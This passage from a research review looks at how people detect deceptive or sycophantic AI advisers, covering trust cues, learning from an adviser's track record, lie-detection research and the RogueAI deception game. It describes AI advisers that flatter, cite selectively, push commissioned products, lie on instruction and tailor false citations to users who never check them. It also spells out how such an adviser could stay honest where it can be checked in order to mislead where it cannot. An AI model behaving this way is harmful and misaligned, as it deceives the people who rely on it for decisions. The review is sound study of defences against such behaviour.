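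Li and Aral likewise found that references raised trust by about as much when some were invalid as when all were sound. But a participant would have had to open the right link to notice an invalid reference. For seven of the nine questions, Li and Aral replaced just one reference with a broken or invented one, and for the other two they changed nothing because Google's own references already included fabrications. References also had a significant effect on trust for only three of the nine topics.

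These findings conflict less than they appear to, because the studies measured different things. Li and Aral, and Ding and colleagues, asked people how much they trusted an answer, while Kim and colleagues recorded whether people adopted it. Kim and colleagues also supplied sources that could expose an error. Any adviser can include a citation, so the presence of one does not protect people from a deceptive adviser that uses citations to win trust. But the adviser usually does not control what the cited page says. If the woman opens the fund's prospectus, she will find the charges there, whatever the chatbot said about them.

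Even so, sources are only a partly reliable cue, because the adviser chooses which to cite. It could link to a genuine page about the fund's best years and leave out the page on charges. It may also benefit from people not opening the links, since 189 of Kim and colleagues' 308 participants never opened a source. The woman is safer looking for the charges herself than reading only what the chatbot has selected.

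### Internal contradictions

Three of the twelve wrong explanations that ChatGPT wrote for Theta contradicted themselves. One put more than two-thirds of South Americans in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. Participants agreed with the contradictory explanations 69.7% of the time and with the consistent wrong ones 83.3% of the time. The contradictions arose by chance and on only three questions, so other features of those questions may explain part of the difference.

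Contradictions in an explanation seem to be a very reliable sign that the answer is wrong, since none of the explanations for right answers contained any. But people underuse this cue, as seven in ten participants still gave Theta's answer even though the researchers expected most readers to be able to spot the contradictions.

A deceptive adviser that knew people looked for contradictions would remove them, so a consistent answer is no evidence of honesty. A contradiction is still a good reason to stop and check, because at least one of the statements must be false. Consistency is harder to maintain when users can ask further questions or compare the answer with facts they already know. But if a chatbot never mentions a fund's charges, the omission creates no contradiction for users to find.

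### Warmth and friendliness

Yazan and colleagues tested the effect of a chatbot's friendliness on 199 people, who answered six multiple-choice questions with its help and could also search the web. The chatbot answered half of the questions correctly. Some participants saw the same answers rewritten in a friendly style, with emojis and the opening words "Amazing question!". Other things being equal, the friendly style about doubled the odds that a participant would agree with a wrong answer.

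Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth increases over-reliance, but they estimate an effect of almost the same size on agreement with right answers as with wrong ones. The effect for right answers narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057, against 0.030 for wrong answers). It seems more likely that friendliness raises agreement with both right and wrong answers. They found no overall effect on accuracy. Participants also saw only a mild difference in warmth between the chatbots, rating the neutral one 4.8 out of 7 and the friendly one 5.7.

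People can't judge an adviser's aims by how friendly it is. A developer can make an AI adviser friendly with a line of instructions, and an adviser with something to sell has more reason than most to be friendly. Yazan and colleagues cite an experiment by Takayanagi and colleagues in which people trusted an outgoing AI financial adviser more, although its guidance was objectively worse.

### Agreement with what one already thinks

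When an honest adviser who thinks independently agrees with someone, that person has good reason to become more confident. In the earlier example of 100 decisions, the woman is right 60% of the time on her own. She and her chatbot agree on 60 of the decisions, and they are right on 50 of those, or 83%. But a chatbot that looks the same to her might find out what she thinks and repeat it. In that case its agreement is no evidence that she is right, and her chance of being right stays at 60%.

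Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested one language model under different instructions. One version was instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement, others were instructed to be agreeable to different degrees, and a baseline version had no such instructions. All were about equally accurate on neutral questions. After a simulated user repeatedly challenged their answers in favour of a wrong one, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6% and the most agreeable version 8.7%.

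People did not prefer the accuracy-first version of the model, though it was more reliable. In one study, 200 participants discussed three policy questions with one version of the model, and in another, 198 used one version for feedback on emails they had written. After the policy discussions, participants trusted the accuracy-first version less than the baseline (3.73 versus 4.26 out of 5) and found it less respectful and less satisfying. The openly agreeable versions scored no better than the baseline, perhaps because the baseline was already very agreeable, siding with the user's stated opinion 71.7% of the time on one published test.

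This does not prove that people knowingly choose a flatterer over an accurate adviser. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on test questions, but their participants discussed matters of opinion. The instructions changed the model's tone as well as its willingness to agree, so participants may have disliked how it disagreed more than the disagreement itself. The emails were about equally good with every version of the model.

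A user can make this cue somewhat more reliable by not revealing her opinion. If the woman asks which of two funds is cheaper without saying which she favours, a flatterer has less to repeat. This would not help against a chatbot on commission, which might agree with her by coincidence.

### The organisation behind the system

People may also judge an adviser by who supplies it or how many others use it. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) calls such signs extrinsic, because they come from outside the model and its development. There is little evidence about them. *Humans, AI, and Context* (2023) reports interviews with users of an app that identifies birds. Most judged the app by how accurate it had been for them, but one reasoned that with "such a wide user base, it would be pretty accurate". Blanchard and colleagues note that researchers have barely studied how a company's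 branding affects trust in its chatbot.

Li and Aral tested whether other users' opinions affect trust. They added a line to some answers saying what percentage of users had supposedly found the AI's information on the topic helpful. They picked the percentage at random, either between 65 and 95 or between 5 and 35, so it was unrelated to the quality of the answer. People still trusted answers with low percentages less than those with high ones.

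An established name is a more reliable cue than a friendly tone, because a company cannot acquire one simply by instructing its chatbot. A company with a good name also has something to lose if its advice turns out to be bad. When a passenger took Air Canada to a tribunal over misleading information from its chatbot, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, but the tribunal held the airline responsible. Reputation and liability protect customers only against bad advice they later discover, however. Customers can also learn little from a bank's good name about whether its chatbot favours the bank's own funds.

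### What people check in real conversations

Experimenters choose which cues participants see and often pay them to be attentive. Biswas and Lin instead studied how users replied to AI answers in 98,007 real conversations. They distinguished checking, where a user asks for evidence or confirmation, from challenging, where a user disputes the answer or offers a correction.

The wording of an answer had little to do with whether users checked or challenged it. When an answer expressed uncertainty, users were 10% more likely to check it and 4% more likely to challenge it, relative to accepting it. When it included a web address, the increases were 73% and 86%. Links may encourage scrutiny, or chatbots may supply them when the subject is already contentious. The topic, the kind of request and the stage of the conversation predicted users' reactions slightly better than the features of the answer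 did, but neither set of factors predicted them well.

Scrutiny was concentrated in a minority of conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned more than 70% of the answers. Such conversations were more common when people wanted technical help than help with writing.

Logs like these cannot show whether users questioned the right answers, or whether any cue distinguishes true answers from false ones, because Biswas and Lin did not know which answers were true. The logs also leave out people who read an answer and never replied, who may have been fully convinced or may have left in disgust. The users had chosen to share their conversations, so they may not be typical. An AI model classified the replies. One human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of those it marked as checks or challenges, but nobody measured how many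 it missed.

Yazan and colleagues had participants install a browser extension that recorded which pages they visited. Of the 199 participants, 82 consulted ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. People were not detectably more or less likely to look elsewhere when the chatbot was wrong. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere, and those who thought a question too hard for the chatbot were more likely to. The chatbot had linked to only about 1% of the ordinary web pages participants visited.

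Whether people checked citations therefore depended mostly on their existing habits. An adviser that could tell from earlier conversations which users never check could give them false citations with little risk of being caught, and give accurate ones to everyone else.

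## Learning from an adviser's record

An adviser can easily adopt a friendly tone or add citations, but it can only build a good record by giving good advice. A decision-maker can use that record if she finds out which advice was right and adjusts how much she relies on the adviser. Earlier experiments suggested that people can judge an adviser even when nobody tells them the right answers. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that people talking to an AI mostly could not do this.

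### Judging an adviser without knowing the answers

In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) ran three studies of how much weight people give to advice and a fourth of how much they will pay for it. People gave more weight to their own opinions than to advice. They formed a view of an adviser quickly but revised it unevenly, which suggests that an adviser can lose a good reputation more easily than gain one.

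Participants in this research could tell good advisers from bad ones even without ground-truth feedback, that is, without learning the right answer after deciding. Jones and colleagues recount that participants guessed the years of historical events, such as the signing of the American constitution, and saw an adviser's best guess and a range. Yaniv and Kleinberger suggested three ways this could have exposed a bad adviser or confirmed a good one. A range from 1100 to 2020 shows that the adviser has little idea. A guess of 1450 is absurd to anyone who knows roughly when the United States began. A guess of 1778 is close enough to the true year, 1787, that a participant who vaguely remembers the date might recognise it as good.

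Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, propose a more general method. Someone who is certain of her own answer can be equally certain that an adviser who disagrees is wrong, so she can learn about advisers by noticing who agrees with her when she is sure. Suppose she is right with probability a, the adviser is right with probability b, and their errors are independent. On a question with two possible answers, they agree with probability:

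agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

If a person is right 70% of the time, she will agree with an adviser who is right 80% of the time in 62% of cases, and with one who is right 60% of the time in 54%. That gap is small, and she would need many questions to notice it. On questions where she is right 95% of the time, the figures are 77% and 59%, so she learns much more from agreement on those questions. If she is only guessing, she will agree with any adviser half the time and learn nothing from it.

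In the first of Pescetelli and Yeung's three experiments, 46 people judged which of two boxes contained more dots. Four simulated advisers, each with a photograph and a voice, were right either 80% or 60% of the time. Half of the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half received no such feedback. Over 500 trials, participants gave more weight to the accurate advisers, and also to those who sounded sure only when they were right. The two groups did not differ reliably, but with only 23 people in each, a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed.

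The method fails when the adviser's errors are not independent of the participant's. In the second experiment, also with 46 people, some advisers agreed with participants often but were inaccurate, while others were accurate but agreed less often. Participants without feedback rated the agreeable advisers as more competent. Accuracy had no detectable effect on their ratings, though it slightly affected how far advice moved their answers. Even participants with feedback gave advisers some credit for agreement.

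The third experiment included three advisers that were equally accurate and agreed with participants equally often overall. One agreed more often when participants were right and sure of it, and another when they were right but unsure. Without feedback, participants trusted the first adviser most, but with feedback they trusted it least, apparently because it told them little they did not already know. A flattering chatbot could therefore earn the trust of the woman choosing a fund by agreeing with whatever she feels sure of, as long as she never learns the right answers.

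### Four experiments with AI advisers

Jones and colleagues tested advisers that could argue their case in conversation. They wrote 30 questions with two possible answers each, half of them about physics and the rest about probability, logic and general facts. One asked whether a helium balloon in a car moves forwards or backwards when the car accelerates (it moves forwards). Students in a pilot study got 47% of the answers right, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

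Participants answered all 30 questions and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers afterwards. In the first three experiments the adviser was GPT-4.5, a language model from OpenAI. Its instructions specified which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. Participants knew only that their adviser "may not always be correct".

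In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer always, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. It agreed with the participant's answer in two conversations and disagreed in the other two. In the fifth it disagreed with every participant, which let Jones and colleagues measure how its record affected participants' willingness to change their minds. The table shows the share of participants who ended the fifth conversation with the adviser's answer.

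| Experiment and adviser | Feedback | Always right before | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI, participants unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: AI, participants unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: AI, participants sure and right | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: AI, participants sure and right | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3: Bare hint, participants sure and right | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
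| 3: Bare hint, participants sure and right | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4: AI, participants sure | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: Human, participants sure | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

In Experiment 1, 123 students learned the right answer after each conversation. They had been very unsure about the fifth question, with an average confidence of 21%. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% of such participants would have switched by chance. An adviser that had been wrong all four times still persuaded 61%. The adviser's record had clearly reduced its influence, but students who were unsure of their own answer often followed it anyway.

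Experiment 2 repeated this with 128 students but gave them no feedback. This time, an adviser that had never been right was as persuasive in the fifth conversation as one that had always been right. Students had resisted some of the false claims in the first four conversations. When the adviser disagreed with them in those conversations, the always-right adviser persuaded them 83% of the time and the never-right adviser 53%.

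One reason these students did worse than the people who judged dots is that their own confidence could not help them assess the adviser. Jones and colleagues chose the first four questions from those a student felt surest about, but picked two that she had answered correctly and two that she had got wrong. An always-right adviser and a never-right adviser would therefore each agree with her on two of the four. This corresponds to a = 0.5 in the formula above, where agreement provides no information about the adviser. Confidence was also a poor guide across the questions as a whole, since 45% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were wrong. People might learn more without feedback on subjects where those who feel sure are usually right.

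The form of the advice may also have made a difference. An adviser choosing between two answers cannot make an absurd guess like 1450. An adviser that can talk can explain away an answer that seems odd.

Experiment 3 made persuasion harder by having the adviser always argue for the wrong answer in the fifth conversation, which was about the question each of the 420 students had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). Jones and colleagues randomly assigned students to receive feedback or not, so differences between the students who took part in the first two experiments could not explain the effect of feedback here. With feedback, the always-right adviser persuaded 67% of students and the never-right adviser persuaded 21%. Without feedback, the rates were 38% and 48%, a difference that chance could explain. The 21% rate was not reliably above the level expected from chance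 switching, so people did learn to disregard a bad adviser when they had both feedback and a firm answer of their own.

Some students in this experiment saw only a hint, a single message naming the supposedly correct answer. Hints persuaded 17% of students overall, compared with 42% for conversations. With feedback, a good record made hints more persuasive too. Jones and colleagues take this as a sign that people learn from a record much as they learn from any valid cue, without needing to build rapport with the adviser. In their main test, the record's effect did not differ reliably between hints and conversations, but a second measure, based on changes in confidence, suggested a larger effect in conversations.

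### AI and human advisers

In Experiment 4, Jones and colleagues gave 263 American adults, recruited online, an adviser that was either another participant or GPT-5, a newer OpenAI model. Everyone received feedback. Across all five conversations, participants with an AI adviser ended up with its answer 83% of the time, compared with 65% for those with a human adviser. In the final conversation, an AI that had always been right was far more persuasive than one that had been right half the time, but a perfect record made no reliable difference for human advisers.

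The human advisers were at a disadvantage because they were ordinary participants who had to argue for whichever answer Jones and colleagues assigned them, which nearly half the time was not the one they had chosen themselves. Even when they argued for the truth, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, such as that Mount Everest "isn't even a mile tall". The AI did so in about 5%. Participants recognised that the always-right humans had seldom been wrong, but rated their reliability at 4.3 out of 7, compared with 5.4 for the always-right AI. Bad explanations may have kept the humans from getting credit for right answers. The experiment does not show that people would ignore the good record of a doctor or an accountant.

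### Whether true answers were more persuasive

People would depend less on an adviser's record if they could recognize false arguments. Jones and colleagues therefore also measured the truth advantage, which is how much more often an adviser persuades people when arguing for a true answer than for a false one. The figures below come from conversations in which the adviser disagreed with the participant.

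| Experiment | Adviser and conversation | Participants' confidence | Persuaded by a true answer | Persuaded by a false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI, first | High | 81% | 61% |
| 1 | AI, fifth | Low | 76% | 82% |
| 2 | AI, first | High | 88% | 54% |
| 3 | AI, first four, no feedback | High | 81% | 48% |
| 3 | Bare hint, first four, no feedback | High | 25% | 32% |
| 4 | AI, fifth | High | 78% | 63% |
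| 4 | Human, fifth | High | 65% | 33% |

The fifth conversation of Experiment 2, in which participants were again unsure, showed no truth advantage either. Several of these comparisons are weak on their own. Chance could explain the gaps for the AI in the first conversation of Experiment 1 and in Experiment 4. In Experiment 3, all the true answers came from the always-right adviser and all the false ones from the never-right adviser. The first conversation of that experiment also showed little sign of a gap.

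The clearest evidence comes from 677 pooled conversations in which the truth of the AI's answer did not depend on its record. The AI persuaded people of true answers 81% of the time and of false ones 71% of the time. The estimated gap was about 1 percentage point among participants who had been 50% confident in their own answer and about 17 points among those who had been 90% confident. The gap grew with confidence almost entirely because people who were right resisted false arguments more strongly when they were confident. People who were wrong accepted true arguments almost as often when they were confident as when they were unsure.

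Confidence probably helps because people who are sure and right tend to know something they can check the argument against. A live conversation gives them an argument to check, whereas a bare hint gives only an answer. Some false answers are also hard to defend at length. One question asked when a jar was half full if the sourdough starter in it doubled in size every day and filled the jar on day 10. The answer is day 9. When GPT-4.5 had to argue for day 5, it gave up in 54% of conversations.

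This protection may be temporary. Across the four experiments, the AI gave up in 8% of the conversations in which it had to defend a false answer, and in only one of 1,467 in which it defended a true one. Excluding the conversations in which it gave up, its overall truth advantage falls just short of statistical significance. GPT-5 never gave up in 702 conversations, but by then Jones and colleagues had dropped the sourdough question and some others that had caused problems.

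Participants who said they enjoyed hard thinking were somewhat harder to persuade, but those who rated themselves knowledgeable about the subject were not. Jones and colleagues looked for several tactics in the conversations, and after controlling for the others, they found that only flattery and misleading statements were associated with greater success. Flattery in the AI's opening message also predicted success, but the researchers did not vary it at random, so it may not have been the cause. The woman choosing a fund asked the chatbot because she was unsure, and Jones and colleagues found almost no truth advantage among unsure people.

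### Noticing errors without knowing their cause

Participants often knew that their adviser had been unreliable. In Experiment 1, they rated how often it had said something incorrect, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 3.0 for the adviser that was always right, 4.6 for the one that was right half the time and 5.6 for the one that was never right. Even without feedback, students in Experiment 2 gave the always-right adviser a lower rating for incorrect statements than the other two.

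They did not always act on this knowledge. Students in Experiment 1 rated the never-right adviser's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet most of them took its answer in the fifth conversation. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports a similar gap between belief and use, in an experiment where an AI recommended whether to classify cases as over or under 21. Participants who received extra information more accurately estimated how often the AI's "over 21" recommendations were right, but they did not use its recommendations in a meaningfully different way.

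Participants in Experiment 1 also couldn't tell why the adviser had been wrong. Jones and colleagues asked them how likely it was that the adviser had made honest errors, and how likely that it had been instructed to argue for wrong answers. For the never-right adviser, the average ratings were 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7. Only the second explanation was true, because GPT-4.5 was following instructions and could have answered the questions correctly without them. The two ratings were almost identical for the other advisers too, so participants seem to have answered both questions by rating how bad the advice was.

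The other experiments add little to this. Students without feedback in Experiment 3 rated the never-right AI as more deceptive than the always-right one, but they followed it no less. How people explain bad advice matters because someone who thinks her adviser is merely mistaken might reasonably keep consulting it on subjects it knows better, which would be a poor response to an adviser working against her.

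### Trust that starts high

Most participants followed the AI from the start, although Jones and colleagues had expected them to begin warily and trust it more as it proved accurate. In Experiment 4, participants followed the AI in 83% of the first conversations in which it disagreed with them, compared with 50% for human advisers. After the AI had given four right answers in a row, the figure was 90%, which was not a reliable increase. Advisers with bad records lost influence when participants received feedback, but without feedback even four false answers in a row made no difference. Jones and colleagues conclude that people lose trust in these advisers rather than gain it.

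That conclusion needs some qualification, because an adviser that starts at 83% has little room to improve. The comparison also favoured the first conversation, because the AI was arguing for the truth in about 80% of first conversations but only half of final ones. When Jones and colleagues compared conversations that were more alike in this respect, a perfect record raised the AI's success from 74% to 90%. A good record probably makes people more likely to follow the AI, but they also follow it before it has one.

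Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, found a milder form of initial trust in a different task. Their model of 200 people's judgements suggests that, before any experience with an AI, people expected it to be right about 65% of the time when it claimed to be 50% confident. This initial trust is reasonable if most AI systems that people have used were honest and fairly accurate, but it means that a deceptive adviser can mislead someone without first earning a reputation.

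The exact figures from the four experiments may not apply to ordinary use. Three of the experiments, which included the only tests without feedback, used students at one American university, mostly around 21 years old. Participants had no money at stake. They had five short conversations in one sitting, averaging 1.2 minutes each in Experiment 1, and Jones and colleagues measured their answers immediately afterwards. People who use a chatbot for months may behave differently. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are older models, and newer ones may argue better or more often refuse instructions to deceive.

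The choice of questions also had a large effect. Jones and colleagues selected them by how confident each participant was. Without feedback, the never-right AI persuaded 89% of students when they were unsure but 48% when they were sure, so neither figure is a general rate at which people follow bad advice. The difference between students with and without feedback is more robust, because it appeared whether they were unsure or confident.

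### How quickly people learn with feedback

Feedback worked in these experiments partly because the advisers differed so much in accuracy. People need only a few answers to tell an adviser that is always right from one that is always wrong. In practice the difference is usually smaller. An adviser that is right 60% of the time has a 38% chance of getting at least seven out of ten questions right, and people could easily mistake it for one that is right 80% of the time.

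In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) studied advisers that differed less sharply. They gave 240 American adults a simulated AI that was right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning travel and 90% when answering questions about pictures. In each of ten trials per task, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

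Biswas and colleagues compared these estimates with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. After c right answers and f wrong ones, a person who follows the rule should put the AI's accuracy at:

p = (S × p₀ + c) / (S + c + f)

Here p₀ is her starting estimate and S is how firmly she holds it, expressed as an equivalent number of answers already seen. If she starts at 70% with S = 10 and the AI is then wrong four times in a row, her estimate should fall to 7/14, or 50%. Participants changed their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have under the rule. In this example, that would leave her at about 60%.

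That average combines two kinds of response. In *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), the same researchers reanalysed the data and found that 67.3% of the estimates did not change at all after feedback. The rest moved almost as far as the rule required. People were more likely to revise an estimate when the outcome surprised them. Some people who left an estimate unchanged may have changed their minds by less than they thought worth reporting, so the figure does not prove that people learned nothing two-thirds of the time.

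With enough feedback, people can also learn to interpret an adviser's stated confidence. Li and Steyvers showed participants an AI's answer and its confidence, asked whether the answer was right, and immediately told them whether their judgment was correct. Over 50 trials, people with an overconfident AI learned to discount its stated confidence and improved from 55% to 87% correct, about as good as people whose AI was well calibrated.

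An AI that was more confident when it was wrong was much harder to learn from. Participants who had this version improved from 42% to 69%, but 44% of them still had not learned the pattern by the later trials, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. An ideal observer could have judged the AI correctly 97% of the time in every version. It would therefore be difficult for users to recognize deception by a chatbot that sounds most confident when it is misleading them, even if they found out the truth after every answer, which they seldom would.

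### Where everyday life supplies feedback

Some advice can be tested quickly and clearly. A programmer who asks for code can run it, and a writer can check a suggested correction against a grammar book. Biswas and colleagues add the example of checking facts against citations, though the citation experiments showed that few people look at them. When advice can be tested quickly, the experiments with feedback are a reasonable model. They suggest that users will learn to rely less on a bad adviser, but more slowly than they should.

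For much other advice, feedback is late, ambiguous or missing. According to Jones and colleagues, the results of financial, dietary and career advice may arrive too late to learn from. The outcome of a job application or a business decision depends on so many other things that people can learn little about the adviser from a failure. Some historical, political and personal questions are never settled. People also tend to ask chatbots about things they do not know, which makes mistakes hard for them to notice.

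The woman choosing a fund could find out within a year whether the chatbot had told her the right charges, because they would appear on her statement. It would take her much longer to learn whether she had chosen the better fund, and even then the result might be luck. Few people make enough such decisions in a lifetime to judge an adviser by the results. She might never learn whether the chatbot had recommended the fund because of a commission.

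She might instead judge the chatbot by its record on other tasks. Biswas and colleagues found that participants carried their opinion of the AI from one task to the next. For every 10 points higher they rated its accuracy at the end of one task, their first estimate on the next task was 3 to 4 points higher, although the AI's accuracy on the two tasks was unrelated. Biswas and colleagues regard this as a failure to start afresh, but some carry-over is sensible when the same system does both tasks, since a generally capable model tends to be better at many things.

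Good grammar corrections are evidence of a chatbot's ability, but a user can learn almost nothing from them about whether its operator earns a commission on funds. The chatbot could be honest, deliberately or not, about everything she can check and so gain her trust on the one question she can't.

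## Telling a deceptive adviser from a mistaken one

When an adviser's record does not reveal its aims, a user might still hope to catch a deception as it happens. She can do so only if deceivers behave differently from honest advisers, she can see the difference, and she uses it when deciding what to believe. Psychologists have tested all three conditions on human liars, and a game at an Italian science festival has since tested them on language models.

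### How well people detect lies

In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, Bond and DePaulo (2006) combined 206 reports of experiments in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying. In a typical experiment, about 40 people each judged 16 statements lasting just under a minute, without training or equipment. Usually half of the statements were lies, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. People were right 54% of the time, correctly judging 61% of the truths and 47% of the lies.

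Guessing by coin toss would have caught slightly more of the lies but also rejected more of the truths. These rates give a d′, the measure of discrimination used in the research on AI advice, of about 0.2, which is half of what people achieved when they had to tell an AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

People who assess honesty for a living were no better than anyone else at detecting lies, so experience does not seem to help. People judged lies they could hear more accurately than lies they could only see, so a chatbot's lack of a face probably does not make its lies much harder to detect.

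### Whether liars give themselves away

People might fail to detect lies because they look for the wrong signs or because liars show few signs. Surveys suggest the first explanation. In 51 of 58 countries, the sign of lying that people named most often was averted eyes, but liars avert their eyes no more than honest people do. People may not know which signs they actually use, so *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) set aside what judges said and measured which behaviours were correlated with being judged a liar.

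People's intuitions about lying are evidently more accurate than their explicit beliefs about it. Eye contact was only weakly correlated with whether judges thought a speaker was lying (−0.15). Judges were much more likely to think speakers were lying if they seemed incompetent (0.59) or ambivalent (0.49). Of the 57 cues that Hartwig and Bond could compare with actual lying, judges relied on only eight that were unrelated to it, and they never got the direction of a cue wrong.

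The lens model shows where the accuracy goes. It splits the correlation between lying and being judged a liar into three factors:

accuracy = Rₑ × G × Rₛ = 0.36 × 0.93 × 0.63 ≈ 0.21

Here Rₑ is how well all the cues together predict whether someone is lying, Rₛ is how well they predict whether judges think so, and G is how closely the two predictions match. If judges made perfect use of the cues, G and Rₛ would both be 1, and accuracy would rise only to 0.36. In studies of other kinds of judgement, such as a doctor's diagnosis, the cues predict the truth with an average Rₑ of 0.80. If cues predicted lying that well and judges used them no better than they do now, accuracy would be about 0.47.

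The formula assumes that judges pick up nothing useful beyond the listed cues. Hartwig and Bond estimate that if judges do pick up something more, G might be between 0.73 and 0.86, which is still high. So people mostly do use the differences between human liars and truth-tellers, but those differences are small. Liars give somewhat fewer details and tell slightly less plausible stories, and most of the 158 cues that researchers have examined are only faintly related to lying, if at all.

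Hartwig and Bond conclude that questioners should try to make liars behave more differently instead of watching them more closely. They describe an experiment in which everyone handled a briefcase and some people then stole a wallet from it. Thieves and innocent people both gave plausible explanations when the interviewer began by revealing that their fingerprints were on the briefcase. But when the interviewer withheld this evidence and asked whether they had touched a briefcase, thieves often denied having been near it.

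The woman choosing a fund could do the same. She could read the charges in the prospectus, then ask the chatbot what the fund costs without mentioning that she knows. A deceptive chatbot might then give a false figure, whereas it could explain away the real one if she quoted it. But a chatbot with outdated data would also give a false figure, so she would catch an error without learning its cause.

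### Believing by default

Participants in the lie-detection experiments called about 57% of statements true, although they knew some might be lies. Psychologists call this tendency truth bias. Schindler and Reinhard (2015), in *Increasing skepticism toward potential liars*, attribute it to the consequences of the two possible mistakes. People avoid wrongly accusing a friend of lying because it can end the friendship. A police officer has more to lose by believing a liar, and both police officers and prisoners tend towards disbelief.

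Timothy Levine's truth-default theory holds that people normally believe what they are told and do not consider that it might be a lie unless something prompts them to (Levine, 2021, *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*). An experimenter who asks "Is this person lying?" provides that prompt, so laboratory results overstate how often people notice lies in ordinary life. Levine's favourite example is the research assistant who poses as a fellow participant in a psychology experiment. Real participants almost never suspect this, so they detect close to 0% of these lies.

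In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, Levine explains why he now considers truth bias useful, though he once thought of it as lazy thinking. People could hardly communicate if they questioned everything, and most people are honest most of the time. He thinks believing by default is sensible where honesty is common and a lie would do little harm, but that suspicion helps where deception is widespread or especially damaging. Suspicion makes people better at judging lies but worse at judging truths, and the two effects roughly cancel out.

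A chatbot's grammar corrections meet Levine's conditions fairly well, but its advice about life savings may not, because a single lie could be expensive and the woman doesn't know how common such lies are. She needs a reason to become suspicious at the right moment, and being generally distrustful may not provide one. Bertram, Lalot and colleagues (2025), in *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?*, found in three studies of 679 people that those who trusted others less were no less likely to judge doubtful statements true.

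Outside the laboratory, people rarely discover a lie by watching the liar. *In their own words* (Junger, Koning and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which Park and colleagues asked people to recall a lie they had discovered. Participants had discovered 32% of the lies through information from other people and 18% through physical evidence. Only 14.9% of the lies were discovered at the time of the telling, and 39.7% took more than a week to discover.

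Junger and colleagues surveyed 2,864 Dutch people about fraud. Of the 958 who had met a fraudster and escaped, 69% said they had recognised the type of fraud. People who mentioned such knowledge were less likely to have lost money, while those who mentioned distrust were more likely to have lost money. This does not prove that distrust is harmful, because they asked people who escaped what had saved them and asked victims what might have saved them. But the results suggest that the woman would gain more from knowing how commissions on funds work than from resolving to be careful.

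### How often an accusation is right

Even when something has made a person suspicious, her verdict means little if lies are rare. Suppose that 5% of statements are lies, and that people judge them as accurately as Bond and DePaulo found. Out of 2,000 statements, the results would be:

| | Judged a lie | Judged true | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lies** | 47 | 53 | 100 |
| **Truths** | 741 | 1,159 | 1,900 |
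| **Total** | 788 | 1,212 | 2,000 |

Only 47 (6%) of the 788 statements judged to be lies are lies. A statement had a 5% chance of being a lie before anyone judged it, so judging it a lie adds almost no information. Judging it true is equally uninformative, lowering the chance of a lie to 4.4%.

The same judges look better in the laboratory, where half the statements are lies. Bond and DePaulo found that 56% of accusations of lying were right at that ratio.

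The table also supports Levine's defence of believing by default. Someone who believed all 2,000 statements would be right 95% of the time, while the judges in the table are right 60% of the time. The judges catch 47 lies but reject 741 truths. Relying on them is the best policy only if believing a lie does between about 16 and 22 times as much harm as rejecting a truth. Below that range it is better to believe everything, and above it, to reject everything.

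The 5% figure is only an example. Bertram and colleagues asked 265 people in Britain what percentage of people they expected to lie to them in any given interaction, and the average answer was 37%. If 37% were the true rate of lying, 41% of accusations would be right.

The rate of misleading advice surely varies with the subject, too. There is little incentive for a chatbot to mislead users about punctuation, but in the sponsored-flight experiments most models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. Levine and Street's *Lie–truth judgments* compares truth-default theory with a rival account in which people reason in roughly this way, using whatever information they have. Users who ask who profits from a recommendation can focus their suspicion where misleading advice is common. Their accusations will then be right more often, even if they are no better at spotting lies.

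### The RogueAI game

What we know about human liars may not apply to AI ones. A language model doesn't get nervous, but its text might differ in other ways when it deceives. *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could detect AI deception, using a game in which one person questions two AI agents, knowing that one of them may lie. Visitors to a science festival in Italy played the game over three days.

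Each game began with an incident, such as an offensive email sent from the festival's account. Both agents ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. The innocent agent was told always to tell the truth, while the guilty one was allowed, but not required, to lie if that helped. Each was told to persuade the player to shut off the other. The player could ask each agent up to four questions, and neither agent saw the other's conversation. The player then chose which agent to shut off and learned whether the choice was right.

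Visitors started 467 games and finished 415. They identified the deceptive agent in 235 of the finished games (56.6%), slightly better than guessing. Players who used all eight questions did no better than average. Success was lowest (46.7%) in a story where the guilty agent also had to impersonate a superhero, although chance could explain the differences between stories.

The players' tactics did not help them much either:

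- In 64.8% of games, players put similar questions to both agents. The players who won had done this only slightly more than those who lost, a difference that chance could explain.
- In 37.1% of games, players accused an agent directly. They won 50.6% of these, compared with 60.2% of the others.
- In 42.9% of games, players asked about facts of the case, such as times or access records. They won 52.8% of these, compared with 59.5% of the others.

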